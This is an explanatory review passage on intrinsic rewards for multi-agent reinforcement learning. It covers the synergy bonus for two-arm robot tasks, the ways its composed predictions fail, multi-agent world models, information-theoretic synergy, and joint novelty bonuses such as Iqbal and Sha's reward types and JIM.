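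Novelty bonuses can also reward variety for its own sake. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration? (2026)* gives an example with a pseudo-count bonus. The agent can either make an inspection, which leaves it with at most two nonzero observations, or keep a display active that produces different readings. Over a long enough run, the bonus rewards the display more, although the variation in its readings provides no evidence about the world.

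### Six tasks that need two agents

Chitnis and colleagues tested both bonuses on six simulated tasks that give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Four of the tasks use two robot arms at opposite ends of a table, and the other two use agents that move around.

| Task | Goal | Why one agent is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle opening | Turn the cap 90° relative to the base | The whole bottle turns |
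| Ball pickup | Lift a slippery ball 25 cm | The ball slips out |
| Corkscrew rotating | Turn the handle 180° relative to the base | The whole corkscrew turns |
| Bar pickup | Lift a long, heavy bar 25 cm | The bar is too heavy |
| Ant push | Push a block to a region with two simulated ants | A lone ant often topples over |
| Soccer | Kick a ball into a region | Both agents must have had the ball first |

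In the arm tasks, the objects' positions and some of their properties, such as the bar's density, changed between episodes. Training ran on 50 simulators in parallel, and each learning curve averages five random seeds. The task reward had a weight of 10 and the bonus a weight of 1, equivalent to an intrinsic weight β of 0.1.

One policy network received the complete state and chose the actions for both agents. This is easier than the decentralized problem, because no agent has to guess what a partner out of view is doing. The experiments therefore test whether the bonus helps a team discover joint actions, but provide little evidence about whether agents with separate views could carry them out. Failed attempts also carried no penalty that could push the agents towards a safe action.

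The comparison included four baselines:

- a policy that chose actions at random
- two single-agent policies, each pretrained to surprise its own forward model and then run together
- a joint policy trained on the task reward only
- a joint policy trained on the task reward plus ordinary surprise

None of these is a rival method for multi-agent exploration, such as a reward for influencing a partner.

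### What the experiments found

On all six tasks, agents learned more efficiently with the synergy bonuses than with the task reward alone or the task reward plus ordinary surprise. In some cases, the team solved the task consistently with as little as a fifth of the samples. These counts include only experience under the task reward, not the 200,000 single-agent samples used to train f_A and f_B.

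Agents given only the task reward still reached decent results after enough training, so random exploration found some successes in these tasks and the bonus mostly made learning faster. On their project page, Chitnis and colleagues describe typical failures without a bonus as runs where the system has not yet received enough positive rewards for the policy to settle.

Adding a reward for ordinary surprise made learning worse than it was with the task reward alone. According to Chitnis and colleagues, the policies learned to exploit the joint model instead of cooperating, affecting the objects in ways that were hard to predict and often useless for the task. Chitnis and colleagues point out that earlier successes with surprise came largely from games, where making progress and seeing new things tend to go together.

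The synergy method had a head start because its single-agent models were already trained. To check whether that explained the result, Chitnis and colleagues gave the surprise baseline extra experience to pretrain its joint model. The baseline improved little and remained significantly worse.

Rewarding surprise can help cooperative learning. *Curiosity-Driven Multi-Agent Exploration with Mixed Objectives (2022)* starts from the idea that individual novelty alone may not help when a task needs many agents to cooperate. It gives each agent a network with two outputs, one predicting the agent's own next observation and the other predicting all agents' next observations. The bonus is the sum of the two prediction errors. In sparse-reward environments, it improved standard cooperative algorithms more than the other bonuses tested.

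The second bonus did better than the first only with the extra gradient. Without it, the second bonus did worse, as expected of a bonus that relies on a model still in training. Its advantage therefore came from easier optimization, not from a better measure of cooperation.

**Three agents.** The method extends to a third agent by applying a third single-agent model to the composed prediction. Chitnis and colleagues made the ant task harder by choosing target regions by hand so that all three ants had to coordinate. In soccer, all three agents had to have the ball at some point before the goal. Random actions almost never succeeded, so training on the task reward alone performed poorly, but the synergy bonus still helped. Averaging the composed prediction over all six possible orders of the agents made little difference. The bonus can also reward effects that do not need all three agents,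 because the composed prediction can miss the effect of two ants pushing together while the third stands idle.

When Chitnis and colleagues set the weight of the task reward to zero, the agents learned to act together but did not solve the task, because the bonus depends only on how far the result is from the composed prediction. Two arms that tilt the bar steeply can therefore earn as much as two arms that lift it level. In a separate test on the bar, the agents learned the task once the task reward's weight was high enough for a success to outweigh the bonuses.

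The bonus helped in soccer even though the task does not fit the theory well. Soccer requires both agents to touch the ball, but not at the same time, so single-agent models could in principle predict a pass and then a shot. The bonus may have helped because earning it brings both agents to the ball, which the task also requires.

### What the skill library contributed

At each step, the policy picked one skill per agent from a short list, such as *top grasp*, *lift* or *twist*, and set that skill's continuous parameters. Chitnis and colleagues designed the arm skills by hand. For the ants and the soccer players, they pretrained four skills that moved the agent up, down, left or right by a chosen amount. The policy therefore did not control joints directly and did not have to learn how to walk or close a gripper.

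The arm tasks and skills come from an earlier paper by the same group, *Efficient Bimanual Manipulation Using Learned Task Schemas* (Chitnis, Tulsiani and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, an episode lasted three steps, and the learned solutions took two or three. The last column below gives the odds of hitting exactly the listed sequence by choosing skills uniformly at random:

| Task | Skills per arm | Learned sequence (left arm / right arm) | Odds |
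|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 3 | top grasp / top grasp, then lift / lift | 1 in 81 |
| Bottle | 4 | top grasp / side grasp, then twist / do nothing | 1 in 256 |
| Ball | 4 | top grasp / move to pose, then do nothing / move to pose, then lift / lift | 1 in 4,096 |
| Corkscrew | 4 | move to pose / side grasp, then move to pose / do nothing, then rotate / do nothing | 1 in 4,096 |

Other sequences would work too, which improves the odds, but the agents also have to find suitable settings, which lowers them. The designers also narrowed the range of settings. In simulation, most grasps had to aim within 10 cm of the object's centre, and a lift could be at most 50 cm. Even with the skills and these limits, the random policy failed to solve the tasks.

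Much of the remaining difficulty was finding the right order of skills. In the 2019 experiments, agents learned extremely fast when the researchers gave them the correct sequence and left only the settings to learn.

The skill library probably also helped the bonus. A random policy that aims its grasps close to the object touches it often, so 100,000 random samples contain many useful contacts. Random joint movements would mostly miss the object. A skill also covers a complete lift, so a single step has a large effect. With joint-level control, each step would move the bar by a few millimetres, and the gap between true and composed outcomes could be small compared with the models' errors. The experiments do not test this, because every method used the same skills.

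Learning without such a library can be much harder. *VTAO-BiManip (2025)* trained two simulated dexterous hands to unscrew a bottle cap, a task similar to bottle opening. Single-stage training never succeeded, which the paper attributes to too little exploration of the many possible two-handed actions. Training had to be divided into two stages, each with its own rewards for the left and right hands.

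### Later work on the same idea

Later papers tend to cite the synergy bonus, extend it or propose alternatives, but few rerun it. *Intrinsic Action Tendency Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning (2024)*, for instance, cites it alongside rewards for social influence. The evidence that the bonus works therefore still rests largely on the 2020 experiments.

In *DAIR*, Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2021) pointed out that in tasks with two arms, the bonus does not prevent one arm from doing all the work while the other stays idle, or the arms from getting in each other's way. The bonus gives no reason to share work that either arm could do alone, since sharing it creates no joint effect. Their solution gives each arm's network an attention mechanism, which spreads a fixed amount of weight over the objects and arms in the scene, and penalizes overlap between the two arms'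 attention. It adds no reward.

In one of their tests, which closely resembles the bar task, two arms with locked grippers lift and rotate a heavy bar. The arms had no predefined skills and received a reward only for an accurate final position. Both DAIR and the same network without the penalty learned the task. DAIR took 18.2 steps on average and the plain network 23.5, but the spread was large and each method had only three seeds. Neither used a synergy bonus, but both used hindsight experience replay. This method stores a failed attempt as if the position reached had been the target, so a lift to the wrong height still counts as a success for that height. Zhang and colleagues did not compare DAIR with the synergy bonus, so their results don't show which approach finds joint lifts faster.

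*COSAC (2026)* uses the difference between joint and separate effects to work out which agent's action produced a shared reward, a problem called credit assignment. In one of its tests, two agents act in turn and receive +1 if their choices have equal parity and −1 otherwise. No sum of one term per agent can represent this reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions to the reward model raised the share of variation it explained in new rewards from 18 to 64 per cent, and the agents learned faster. This method measures the joint effect on the reward, so it has no effect to measure while every reward is zero. The synergy bonus measures the joint effect on the object's position, which can change long before the first success.

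Aydeniz and colleagues offer the closest recent alternative, which rewards each agent for its own contribution to the team's exploration. They compare the agent's current observation with a counterfactual in which that observation has not changed since the previous step. The reward depends on how common each version is among the team's earlier observations in the episode. The method needs no forward models and no pretraining phase in which each agent acts alone. But it does not address the physical question behind the synergy bonus, because the counterfactual holds the agent's observation fixed and does not estimate what its teammates would have achieved without it.

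Son and colleagues write that intrinsic-reward methods for cooperative learning often depend on added rewards that are hard to tune, or on short-term novelty from local prediction errors. Both criticisms can be made of the synergy bonus, since it needs a suitable weight and considers only the next step. The bonus Son and colleagues propose uses a learned measure of how far apart situations are in time to draw agents towards distant ones.

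## Predicting a joint effect from single-agent models

The synergy bonus rewards the distance between the actual outcome and the one predicted by applying two single-agent models one after the other. It measures cooperation only if this composed prediction describes what the agents would have achieved without each other. For this to hold, both models must be accurate in every state the agents reach during training, the object's state must capture everything about agent A's action that is relevant to agent B, and the order of the models must not matter. Even then, the bonus rewards every departure from the prediction, whether or not it helps.

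### Four small cases

Suppose two arms lift a bar off a table, neither arm can lift it alone, and we measure only how far the bar moves. f_A and f_B both predict no lift, but the bar rises 25 cm, so the bonus is 25 cm. The prediction need not be exact, since if the models wrongly predicted a rise of 10 cm, the bonus would still be 15 cm.

Now suppose both arms push a light block in the same direction, where A alone would move it 4 cm and B alone would move it 3 cm. The composed prediction is 7 cm, the block moves 7 cm, and the bonus is zero. This is the intended result, since the arms could have moved the block just as far by pushing one after the other.

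Friction blurs the line between these cases. Suppose each arm pushes with 10 newtons against 8 newtons of friction. The net force is 2 newtons for one arm and 12 for both, so both arms together move the block six times as far in the same short time. If one arm alone moves it 1 cm, the composed prediction is 2 cm, the true distance is 6 cm, and the bonus is 4 cm. As friction increases, the bonus peaks at 5 cm when friction reaches 10 newtons, just enough to stop either arm alone, then falls to zero at 20 newtons, when both arms together can't move the block.

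The order in which the models are applied matters when one action moves the object out of the other agent's reach. Suppose A alone would lift a block 10 cm, and B alone would push it 5 cm sideways. When they act together, B's hand touches the block only as it leaves the table, and moves it 2 cm. If f_A is applied first, the block is already in the air and B's hand passes under it. If f_B is applied first, the block slides the full 5 cm, and A then either lifts it or closes its gripper on empty space.

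| Calculation | Predicted move (sideways, up) | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| f_A first | 0 cm, 10 cm | 2.0 cm |
| f_B first, A catches the block | 5 cm, 10 cm | 3.0 cm |
| f_B first, A misses the block | 5 cm, 0 cm | 10.4 cm |
| Average of the first two predictions | 2.5 cm, 10 cm | 0.5 cm |

The bonus for the same event ranges from 0.5 to 10.4 cm. Averaging the predictions, as Chitnis and colleagues did in one test with three agents, makes the calculation symmetric but can produce a position that no order predicts. If the block had gone straight up, as the f_A-first calculation predicts, averaging would have given a bonus of 2.5 cm. A stricter rule would compute the bonus for every order and keep the smallest, which would be 2 cm for the real event (if A catches the block) and zero for the straight lift.

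Either rule takes a lot of computation for large teams, because n agents have n! possible orders, which is 6 for three agents, 120 for five and about 3.6 million for ten. The order made little difference to the three-agent teams of Chitnis and colleagues, probably because two pushes end in roughly the same place in either order. They expected it to matter more as teams grow and left the question to later work.

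The last case is interference. A pushes the block hard enough to move it 5 cm to the right, but B's hand rests against its right side and the block doesn't move. f_A has no input for B's body, so it predicts 5 cm. B is idle, so f_B adds nothing. The prediction is therefore wrong by 5 cm, and the pair receives the same reward as for a joint lift of 5 cm.

Chitnis and colleagues used a partial safeguard. When the two agents were about to collide, the system tried to return them to where they were before the skill and gave zero reward for that step. It also gave zero reward when an arm could not reach the pose a skill required. These rules cover arms that run into each other, but not arms that obstruct each other through an object.

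A distance has no direction, so it cannot show whether the agents helped or hindered each other. It also depends on the units. Chitnis and colleagues used a plain Euclidean distance over position and orientation, and stored orientation as a quaternion, four numbers that describe a rotation. If positions are in metres, an unpredicted lift of 25 cm counts for 0.25 and an unpredicted turn of 90° for 0.77.

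### Errors that look like cooperation

Chaining the two models applies them to states outside the solo experience they were trained on. For example, if f_A predicts a block 10 cm above the table, f_B receives a block in the air, but its training data included airborne blocks only when B was gripping them. Any error f_B then makes can add to the bonus.

A small error in f_A's prediction can also grow when f_B is applied to it. Suppose A slides a block 7 cm to a spot where B's hand pushes it 5 cm sideways, and acting together has exactly the same effect as acting in turn. B's hand touches only blocks that have moved at least 6.5 cm. If f_A predicts a 6 cm slide, f_B predicts no push. The composed prediction is then off by √(1² + 5²) ≈ 5.1 cm, although f_A was off by only 1 cm.

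*AnyGoal* (2026) concerns world models, which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions. It distinguishes extrapolating to unfamiliar things from predicting the result of a familiar action in a familiar state when the two never occurred together. It treats the second as the essential test, because a model trained on one policy's behaviour can reach zero training error without learning what actions do. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, the model can predict what follows from the state alone.

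Random pretraining avoids this problem because f_A and f_B see many actions in the same state. Chitnis and colleagues suggest that other kinds of solo exploration could replace random exploration. A skilled solo policy would reach more useful states, but it would again take only one action in each state. Neither kind of data includes a block that a partner is holding in the air. A designer could subtract the models' typical error on solo data from the bonus, but this would not account for their errors in states that only two agents can reach.

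Chaining the models also counts passive motion twice. Suppose the block rides on a conveyor belt that moves 4 cm per step, and both arms are idle. f_A predicts 4 cm, and f_B starts from there and predicts 8 cm, but the block moves only 4 cm. The idle arms therefore receive a reward of 4 cm at every step. The 2020 arm tasks mostly avoid this problem because a bottle or a bar lies still until an arm touches it.

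### What the object's state leaves out

In those experiments, s_env did not include which agents were touching the object or how fast it was moving. In the soccer task, the ball may still be rolling when the next step begins. Neither model has the ball's speed as an input, so the bonus can reward the agents for that rolling.

The missing grip information also produces false rewards. Suppose A holds a block 10 cm up and both arms keep still. f_A receives the pose of A's gripper and can predict that the block stays. f_B receives the position of a block in the air and the pose of B's empty gripper. If f_B predicts a fall, A receives a reward of 10 cm per step for holding the block alone.

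Yet the same omission is why opening the bottle earns a bonus. If the state recorded that something was holding the base, and f_B had been trained on clamped bottles, f_B would correctly predict that only the cap turns. The bonus would vanish, although opening the bottle would still take two hands. The agents' reward for cooperating therefore depends partly on what the designer left out of the state.

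### Three agents, or many steps

Suppose a block needs two agents to move it 6 cm, and a third agent adds nothing. Composing three single-agent models predicts no movement, so the bonus is 6 cm whether two push or all three do. Isolating the part that needs all three takes predictions for pairs as well. Let Δ be the distance the block moves when only the listed agents act:

$$I_{ABC} = \Delta_{ABC} - \Delta_{AB} - \Delta_{AC} - \Delta_{BC} + \Delta_A + \Delta_B + \Delta_C .$$

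For a block that only three agents can move, this gives 6 cm. For the block that any two can move, it gives 6 − 18 + 0 = −12 cm, and the negative sign means the third agent is not needed. The calculation requires a prediction for every smaller group, or 6 groups for three agents and 1,022 for ten.

The bonus can entirely miss cooperation that is spread over time. *COMBO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests its method partly on 2D-FetchQ, in which two agents must hold buttons to unlock rooms and fetch the treasure inside. Suppose A holds the button and the open door is part of s_env. If f_B has learned what happens inside an open room, it correctly predicts that B picks up the treasure. The bonus is then zero at every step, although B could not have entered without A.

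Comparing whole sequences would fix this example. If A took all ten of its steps before B took its ten, the door would close before B arrived, so the composed prediction would leave the treasure in the room. But two sequences of ten steps can interleave in 184,756 ways, and the single-agent models' errors accumulate over all twenty steps.

### Adding effects, or leaving an agent out

Composition is one way to define a joint effect that exceeds its parts. A simpler way is to predict each agent's effect from the same starting state, relative to what happens if neither acts, and add the two. The order of the agents then doesn't matter, and f_B never has to start from f_A's output. A third way is to replace one agent's action with doing nothing (a *no-op*) and measure how much the outcome changes. The table applies all three to small examples, assuming perfect models. In the drawer example, both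 arms push a drawer that either could close alone.

| Event | True move | Composition pays | Sum of effects pays | No-op: change due to A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bar | 25 cm | 25 cm | 25 cm | 25 / 25 cm |
| Light block, pushes add up | 7 cm | 0 | 0 | 4 / 3 cm |
| Drawer | 10 cm | 0 | 10 cm | 0 / 0 |
| Push blocked by B's resting hand | 0 | 5 cm | 5 cm | 0 / 0 |
| Conveyor belt, idle arms | 4 cm | 4 cm | 0 | 0 / 0 |

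Adding effects fails on the drawer because it predicts 20 cm of travel in a drawer that has only 10. Composition gets the drawer right because f_B starts from a closed drawer. On the conveyor belt, adding effects works and composition fails. The no-op comparison avoids both errors, but it rewards the agents for the light block because it measures whether an agent made a difference rather than whether the agents needed each other.

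Detecting the obstruction in the blocked push also depends on what "without B" means. B is already doing nothing, so replacing its action with a no-op changes nothing. Removing B's arm from the scene would let the block move 5 cm and expose the obstruction. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses removal. Its dynamics model trains on episodes that contain different subsets of the objects and agents, so it can predict a step with one of them missing. If the removal changes the prediction, the method counts an interaction. It uses these interactions to choose which past attempts to learn from, not as a reward. The method matched earlier ones in an artificial test domain and performed well in simulated robotics.

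### Synergy in information theory

Information theory defines synergy without any reference to positions. Mutual information, I(T; X), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about an outcome T. *Partial information decomposition*, which Williams and Beer introduced, splits the information that two sources give about an outcome into four parts. *Partial Information Decomposition of Electronic Observables Along a Reaction Coordinate* (2026), a chemistry paper, describes them as redundancy R (available from either source), two unique parts U (available from one source only) and synergy S (available only from the pair):

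$$I(T;X,Y) = R + U_X + U_Y + S, \qquad I(T;X) = R + U_X, \qquad I(T;Y) = R + U_Y .$$

*The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement-learning agents. Its example of synergy is depth perception, which needs both eyes open at once.

Suppose each of the two robots independently pulls or rests with equal chance, and the bar rises only if both pull. Together, their choices give 0.81 bits of information about the outcome, and each choice alone gives 0.31 bits. Under Williams and Beer's original redundancy measure, the redundancy R is 0.31 bits, neither robot has unique information, and the synergy S is 0.5 bits.

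Now suppose the robots have learned to pull at the same moments, still half of the time. Either robot's choice is then enough to predict the outcome, so R is 1 bit and S is zero, although the bar is as heavy as before. Once they pull at every step, the outcome is certain and all four parts are zero. This kind of synergy depends on how the agents currently behave as well as on the physics. As a reward, it would shrink as the team became reliable, whereas the synergy bonus would not.

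The definition is also hard to extend to larger teams. The decomposition has 4 parts for two sources, 18 for three, 166 for four and 7,579 for five. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that the number of higher-order synergy terms grows faster than exponentially. It also describes summaries that take less computation, such as the O-information, but this gives only the net balance between synergy and redundancy. For the robots that choose independently, it gives 0.19 bits towards synergy, without showing that this is 0.5 bits of synergy minus 0.31 of redundancy. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) notes that the parts found for a subsystem can also be inconsistent with those found for the whole.

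### World models that learn the joint effect

Researchers who build multi-agent world models face the same gap between single and joint effects, but they want to close it. *MA-JEPA* (2026) notes that predicting each agent's future from its own history ignores what the others do at the same moment. Its predictor therefore takes the joint action as input, but still outputs a separate prediction for each agent.

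In *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025), each agent has its own model and the models run in turn, much as in a composed prediction. But each model also receives the actions and predicted states of the agents before it, whereas f_B receives only the object's predicted position.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues measured how much this information improves prediction in a simulated task where two robot hands open a bottle cap. They collected 50,000 steps of random actions and trained three models of equal size. The sequential model and a centralized one, which sees everything at once, had similarly low prediction errors. Separate models without communication had much higher errors. When the researchers passed the messages through a recurrent network, which is sensitive to the order of its inputs, the robots performed worse than with no communication.

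In *Revisiting Multi-Agent World Modeling from a Diffusion-Inspired Perspective*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) present DIMA, a model that starts with a noisy guess at the next state and refines it using one agent's action at a time. They argue that the order of these actions must not affect the result, because the agents act simultaneously, and they train on random orders to enforce this. Predictions under random, ascending and descending orders stayed visually consistent for at least 10 steps and differed noticeably by step 12. Policies trained inside DIMA did about as well overall as those trained inside a model that received all actions at once, and their results varied less between runs.

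Both models solve the ordering problem by learning from agents that act together. This makes them unsuitable as a composed prediction, because a model that has learned the joint lift predicts it and the bonus disappears. They could, however, serve as f_joint in the second synergy bonus.

COMBO stays closer to the idea of adding separate effects. It generates video of the next few moments with a diffusion model, which removes noise from an image sequence in many small steps. At each step it predicts the noise ε without any action, then adds the change that each agent's action a_i makes on its own:

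$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + \omega\sum_i\big(\epsilon(a_i) - \epsilon_{\varnothing}\big),$$

where ω sets the strength of the actions' influence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues first trained it on single-agent actions and then fine-tuned the sum on joint actions, so the finished model also contains some knowledge of joint effects. Human judges checked 20 generated videos per condition. In a puzzle game, 95 per cent were accurate when one agent acted and 75 per cent when several did. In a cooking task, both figures were 100 per cent. A robot video model without this composition fell from 65 to 20 per cent in the game and from 85 to 25 per cent in cooking. The tasks probably suit addition, because each agent works mostly within its own reach on a shared table.

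Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Scalable Multi-Agent World Modeling across Scene Geometries*, build the distinction into Khora, a model that simulates players in a shooting game. A fixed rule computes where each player's own controls would take them, and a learned correction adds the rest. The correction resembles a synergy bonus, but it covers terrain and collisions as well as other players, so it would also reward a player for walking into a wall.

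### New teams and new combinations

To guide exploration, a model trained on some combinations of agents must predict the outcomes of combinations it hasn't seen, because exploring means trying unfamiliar joint actions. COMBO learned from four agents and then helped teams of three and two finish every puzzle, in 15.0 and 10.5 steps on average, compared with 17.5 for four. Generalizing to smaller teams is easier than generalizing to larger ones, because every interaction that remains was already possible in the larger team.

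*Gamma-World* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends a video model from two players to four without further training. The model gives every player an identity at the same mathematical distance from all the others, so no player has a special slot. Training drew two of four identities at random each time, which prepared the model to use all four. The evidence for four players consists of example videos, as does the evidence that the model can treat a robot's two arms as two agents. Liu, He and colleagues note that the model does not enforce physical constraints.

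Zhao, Wu and colleagues later trained Gamma-World on their own game data and measured how far its videos were from real footage. It scored 297 with two views and 272 with four (lower is better), against 37 and 39 for Khora, though the scored clips differed between models. Gamma-World did not get worse with more players, but its videos were far from the real ones. Hiding the other players' states from Khora's renderer worsened its score from 37 to 52 with two views, from 39 to 73 with four and from 54 to 105 with eight. The eight-view test had only 159 cases, and part of the decline may come from giving a trained network an unusual input. These scores also measure how the video looks, whereas a synergy bonus depends on the object being in the right place.

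For robot arms, the closest evidence is on policies, not forward models. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements of two arms. They trained the networks on 600 demonstrations, then had them perform the same skills in a new order, with new timing, or combined across tasks. A rule-based scheduler assigned each arm its skills, so the networks only had to carry out the plan. A standard network succeeded in 37.00 per cent of trials on familiar combinations and 2.94 per cent on new ones.

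Controlling each arm with its own network raised success on new combinations to only 5.53 per cent. The best design, with separate parameters for each skill and limits on how much each arm's controls could draw on the other arm's data, reached 21.53 per cent. The separate networks still completed almost as many of the required intermediate steps, 40.64 per cent compared with 44.25 per cent. The arms could grasp the objects, but in tasks that required them to finish together, they did not wait for each other and collided. Even the best design succeeded in only 8.67 per cent of the trials where only the timing changed.

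## Rewarding new joint situations

Unlike the synergy bonus, a novelty bonus needs no forward models of what each agent does alone, because it rewards a team for reaching situations it has rarely been in. The designer still has to decide whose observations to use. *Local novelty* measures how new one agent's observation is, and *joint novelty* measures how new the combination of all agents' observations is.

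### Why local novelty sends agents to the same places

Suppose two robots search a building for missing people, and each keeps its own count of its visits to each room. Both start at the entrance, where the nearest unvisited room offers each the quickest bonus, so both go there. Robot A's visit lowers that room's bonus only for A, so robot B still earns the full bonus for searching a room that A has just left.

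Local novelty can also run out before the agents have tried much together. Two agents on a line with 40 positions can each visit every position in 39 moves, but by then the team has been in at most 40 of its 1,600 joint positions, or 2.5 per cent. If the task gives a reward only when agent A is at one particular position and agent B is at another, both positions may have lost their novelty even though the agents have never occupied them at the same time. A bonus based on counts of joint positions would still have its full value for the untried combinations, of which there are at least 1,560.

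Joint counts scale poorly because the number of joint situations, like the number of joint actions, grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent can occupy 40 positions, three agents have 64,000 joint positions, four have 2.56 million and ten have about 10 quadrillion. In a simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second, four agents that never repeated a joint position could visit them all in 43 minutes, while ten agents would need about 330,000 years.

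### Five ways to use teammates' counts

Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counted each agent's visits separately but let each agent's bonus depend on its teammates' counts. A grid cell that an agent has visited N times has a novelty of 1/N^0.7 for that agent. When an agent enters a cell, its bonus combines the cell's novelty values for all agents.

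The table lists their five combinations. In its example, agent A has visited a cell 100 times (novelty 0.04) and agent B once (novelty 1).

| Reward type | Rule | A enters | B enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The agent's own novelty | 0.04 | 1 |
| Minimum | The lowest novelty among all agents | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Covering | A bonus only if the cell is newer to this agent than to the average agent | No bonus | Bonus |
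| Burrowing | A bonus only if the cell is less new to this agent than to the average agent | Bonus | No bonus |
| Leader-follower | The leader (here A) burrows and the others cover | Bonus | Bonus |

Minimum rewards send agents only to places that no agent knows well. Covering rewards make agents keep swapping regions. Burrowing rewards keep each agent working outwards from its own region until it reaches a dead end. Iqbal and Sha wanted no bonus to rise when any agent becomes more familiar with a cell. Covering does not quite meet this condition, because one agent's visits lower the average novelty and can trigger another agent's bonus.

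They tested the five types in a gridworld where agents start in a central room and look for treasures. One action in ten is replaced by a random one, and "wormholes" that open and close send agents back to the start. There were three tasks. In one, the team had to collect every treasure, so spreading out helped. In another, all agents had to collect the same treasure. In the third, each agent had its own assigned treasure. These are the average numbers of treasures found by two agents, over six runs:

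| Task | Independent | Minimum | Covering | Burrowing | Leader-follower | Learned selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.14 | 1.62 | 0.13 | 1.98 | 0.18 | 2.00 |
| Same treasure | 2.00 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 0.98 | 1.73 | 1.83 |
| Assigned treasures | 1.39 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 2.00 |

When the agents had to spread out, burrowing was nearly perfect and independent rewards were almost useless. When both had to reach the same treasure, independent rewards were perfect, and burrowing scored about what a team would get if only one agent arrived. The comparison between tasks is not fully controlled, because the wormholes opened much faster in the spreading task, which made the whole map harder to explore. But the same reversal appeared in VizDoom, a 3D maze that the agents see in first person. Burrowing scored 1.94 and independent rewards 0.94 when the agents had to spread out,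 while burrowing scored 0.63 and independent rewards 1.52 when they had to reach the same treasure.

### Learning which reward to use

Nobody knows beforehand which type of bonus will suit a new task, so Iqbal and Sha trained a set of policies for each type and a selector to choose among them. The policies share a store of past experience. The system can compute all five bonuses for any stored step, so every policy learns from every episode. At the start of each episode, the selector picks one type for the whole team. It becomes more likely to pick a type whose extrinsic return was above the running average, and an entropy term keeps it from settling on one type too early.

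The selector matched or beat the best fixed type on most tasks. With assigned treasures, it scored 2.00, against 1.39 for the best fixed type. Burrowing agents commit to a region early and may never leave, even if it is the wrong one. In two runs that Iqbal and Sha examined, the selector switched to burrowing only when the team was finally learning the task. They suggest that the selector did better because it could wait to burrow until each agent's region happened to contain its own treasure.

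When agents had to reach the same treasure, the selector did worse than leader-follower rewards. With three agents in the gridworld, agents trained with the selector found 1.80 treasures, compared with 3.00 for those trained with leader-follower rewards. In VizDoom, they found 1.23, compared with 1.93. Iqbal and Sha suspect that these tasks require agents to commit early to one way of exploring, while the selector spends its early episodes trying all five. The selector also learns only from extrinsic return. Until the team finds a treasure, every policy receives the same small time penalty, so the selector has no basis for choosing among them when exploration matters most.

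### One novelty value for the whole team

Toquebiau and colleagues measure the novelty of the combination directly. Their method, Joint Intrinsic Motivation (JIM), strings all the agents' observations together into one vector **o** and gives every agent the same bonus, the product of two terms:

$$r_t^{\text{int}} = \underbrace{\max\big[\mathrm{RND}(\mathbf o_{t+1}) - \alpha\,\mathrm{RND}(\mathbf o_t),\,0\big]}_{\text{lifelong}} \times \underbrace{\sqrt{2\,b(\mathbf o_{t+1})}}_{\text{episodic}}$$

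*Lifelong novelty* measures how new a joint situation is compared with everything the team has encountered since training began. It uses the prediction error from random network distillation (RND). The term is the new situation's error minus α times the previous situation's error, with α set to 0.5, or zero if the result is negative. If the team moves from a familiar joint situation with an error of 0.1 to a new one with an error of 1, the term is 0.95, and moving back gives zero.

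With only this term, the team could step back and forth across the edge of familiar territory and collect the bonus on every second step until the error had shrunk. *Episodic novelty*, which compares a situation only with the current episode, makes this less profitable. It uses

$$b(\mathbf o) = \psi(\mathbf o)^\top C^{-1}\psi(\mathbf o), \qquad C = \lambda I + \sum_{\text{earlier steps}} \psi(\mathbf o_k)\,\psi(\mathbf o_k)^\top ,$$

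where the network ψ summarizes the observation. Training ψ to reveal which action led from one step to the next makes it keep the parts of the observation that the agents can control. If ψ gave every joint position its own separate coordinate, b would be 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits in the episode. With λ = 0.1, the episodic factor √(2b) would be 4.5 on the first visit, 1.3 on the second and 0.5 on the tenth. The learned version extends this to continuous observations, where no situation recurs exactly.

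Toquebiau and colleagues added JIM to QMIX and compared the result with plain QMIX and with a local version, in which each agent computes its bonus by applying the same formula to its own observation. The three algorithms were otherwise identical, and the networks that computed the two bonuses were of similar size.

**A narrow peak.** In their *rel_overgen* task, two agents move along a line of 40 positions, and each sees only its own position. The reward depends on where both of them are:

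$$r = \max\Big(12 - \tfrac{\delta}{40}\,d_+^2,\; -\tfrac{1}{320}\,d_-^2\Big).$$

Here d₊ is the distance from the joint position to the best one, and d₋ is the distance to a safe one in the opposite corner. Over most of the grid, the reward increases towards the safe corner, where it is 0. It climbs to 12 only close to the best corner, and the parameter δ sets how narrow that peak is. With δ = 30 and the peak exactly in the corner, the reward is positive at only 15 of the 1,600 joint positions.

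Toquebiau and colleagues say the peak covers 0.013 per cent of joint positions in the hardest version. That figure cannot be exact, because a single position is 0.0625 per cent of the grid, but the target is tiny. Over 15 runs, plain QMIX never found a positive reward in this version. The local bonus helped somewhat, and JIM still did well on average.

Unlike in the climbing game, the payoff here depends on positions, which QMIX can represent more easily, so the main obstacle is reaching the peak often enough, and a joint bonus helps with that. All three versions also used prioritized replay, which trains more often on steps whose value the network predicted badly, so they trained on the rare reward of 12 disproportionately often.

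Toquebiau and colleagues had to make the four-agent version easier. They lowered δ to 0.9, which makes the reward positive on roughly 4 per cent of the 2.56 million joint positions if the peak is exactly in the corner. They also lowered each agent's initial rate of random actions from 0.3 to 0.1. At 0.3, at least one of the four agents acts at random on 76 per cent of steps, so the team rarely carries out a joint plan. At 0.1, the figure is 34 per cent.

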